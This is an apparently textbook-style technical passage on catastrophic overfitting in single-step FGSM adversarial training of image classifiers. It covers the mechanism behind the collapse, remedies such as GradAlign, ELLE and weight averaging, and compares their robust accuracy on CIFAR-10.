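FGSM training works at first. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at $8/255$, and for more than 20 epochs PGD raised the loss at most 5% more than FGSM did. Then, around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, and gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Wong, Rice and Kolter had identified this collapse earlier and named it catastrophic overfitting.

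The collapsed network masks gradients differently from a very confident network, whose gradients vanish. The collapsed network's gradient can be large, but it predicts the loss only very close to the image. For example, suppose a function of one variable rises at a rate of 10 up to a distance of 0.5 and then falls at the same rate. A single step of length 0.5 in the direction of the gradient changes the output by 5, but a step of length 1 leaves it unchanged. One cell boundary where the slope changes by 20 is enough to cause this.

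FGSM training can favor such a bend because the bend lowers the loss at the one point where the step lands. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an early sign of the collapse: on a few training images, the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. Penalizing these "abnormal" examples prevents the collapse with little extra computation.

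Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the mechanism to individual ReLUs in a convolutional network with one hidden layer and four filters. After the collapse, one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise. On a clean image its pre-activations were mostly negative, so most of its neurons were off and had no influence on the gradient. Small random noise turned nearly half of them on. The filter's weights and its outgoing weights had both grown much larger than those of the other filters, so each switch changed the slope a lot, as the product $\|a_j\|\,\|\nabla z_j\|$ implies. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

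They couldn't find such filters in deep networks, where many neurons may jointly produce the effect. The small example still shows that a collapse doesn't require depth or many parameters.

A popular remedy was to start the single step from a random point in the cube. Wong and colleagues thought this helped because it made the training attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD's perturbations onto the corners of the cube, where FGSM's always lie. This gave 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so the variety of the attacks doesn't explain the benefit.

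Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the average perturbation, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. At a budget of $8/255$ with the recommended settings, the average $\ell_2$ length matches that of plain FGSM with a step of about $7/255$. Plain FGSM with this shorter step reached 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. With the full $8/255$ step, it reached 36.35%. All three runs stopped early to avoid the collapse. Without early stopping, the random start raised the largest workable budget only from $6/255$ to $9/255$.

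Using two steps can also raise the budget at which training fails. Two-step training failed completely for Qin and colleagues at $8/255$. Andriushchenko and Flammarion made it work at that budget by setting each step to half the budget, but it still collapsed at larger budgets.

### Penalties that prevent the collapse

GradAlign, the remedy of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, adds a penalty on misaligned gradients to FGSM training:

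$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(x),\, \nabla_x \ell(x + \eta)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is random noise within the budget. Unlike CURE, it doesn't fall when all gradients shrink, so it separates a steady slope from a small one. It also weights boundaries by their effect. Starting from $(1, 0.4)$ in the two-neuron network, turning off the first neuron leaves a cosine of 0.89 with the original gradient, while turning off the second leaves 0.45.

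With GradAlign, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 avoided catastrophic overfitting at perturbation budgets up to $32/255$ and in runs of up to 200 epochs. But the penalty differentiates a gradient, which requires double backpropagation and made training about three times slower. In a two-class ReLU network, the penalty, like one on the Jacobian, gives the biases no training signal, because the softmax factor cancels in the cosine.

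*Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting* (Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ELLE, which penalises the local linearity error. This error measures how far the loss departs from a straight line between two random points near the image. Computing it requires only values of the loss, so ELLE avoids double backpropagation. A variant, ELLE-A, applies the full penalty when the error rises more than two standard deviations above its past average, then lets the penalty decay.

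Training one CIFAR-10 network for 30 epochs took 5.06 minutes with FGSM alone, 6.29 with ELLE and 15.89 with GradAlign. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training method | At $8/255$ (%) | At $16/255$ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with CURE | 43.60 | 18.25 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 44.66 | 17.46 |
| FGSM with ELLE | 42.78 | 18.28 |
| FGSM with ELLE-A | 44.32 | 18.03 |
| Ten-step PGD | 46.95 | 24.77 |

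The penalty that takes less compute performs about as well as those that take more. A locally linear loss prevents the collapse, but all of these penalties still perform worse than PGD training, particularly at the larger perturbation budget.

ELLE outperforms N-FGSM, a competing method that adds noise of up to twice the budget before the step, in harder conditions. In a wide residual network trained for 200 epochs, N-FGSM had 41.86% accuracy under PGD at $8/255$ and ELLE had 39.41%. At $26/255$, N-FGSM had collapsed to 0.00%, while ELLE kept 14.25%. The penalty therefore guards against collapse, but slightly reduces robustness when no collapse would have occurred. It also uses more memory because it evaluates three extra points per image.

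Penalising output changes cannot reliably replace penalising deviation from linearity. GAT, another one-step method, penalises the difference between the logits at the image and at a random nearby point, which pushes the network towards being constant there. At $16/255$, its accuracy under AutoAttack collapsed to 0.54%, and adding ELLE-A raised it to 13.83%.

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) combines another penalty on the linear approximation error with a rescaled attack step. However, *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) concludes from experiments on a simple network that high local linearity might be sufficient to prevent catastrophic overfitting but is not necessary.

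### The collapse at finer resolution

Training logs usually record one measurement per epoch, which makes the collapse in robust accuracy look instantaneous. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the weights of an FGSM-trained ResNet18 every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack and the PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

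Finer measurements show that the bending comes before the drop in accuracy, with this cosine falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over the preceding 200 to 300 batches. A weak iterated attack can miss the failure. After the collapse, accuracy under an attack with three steps of $2/255$ rose to 86%, even though ten steps broke the network.

Further training doesn't restore robustness because the training loss depends on an attack that no longer works, so minimizing it barely moves the weights back towards robust ones. Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but reduced robustness by 69–77%.

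The proposed remedy replaces the weights with their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images drops sharply. When added to a method that penalises differences between clean and attacked logits, it prevented the collapse in every run and reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it reached 27.15%, slightly better than the multi-step reference, with about half the computation. The reset fails for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts along with the weights. With the logit penalty but no reset, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed.

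Other recent papers describe what the collapsed network has learned. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the training perturbation to the trigger in a backdoor attack, a pattern that a network learns to respond to regardless of the rest of the image. That would fit the jump in FGSM accuracy to 86.7%, since a network that recognises the perturbation could use it to help classify the image. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely loses the features it had used for several classes at once. Neither account requires the cells to shrink, because a few boundaries with large slope changes would be enough to produce either effect.
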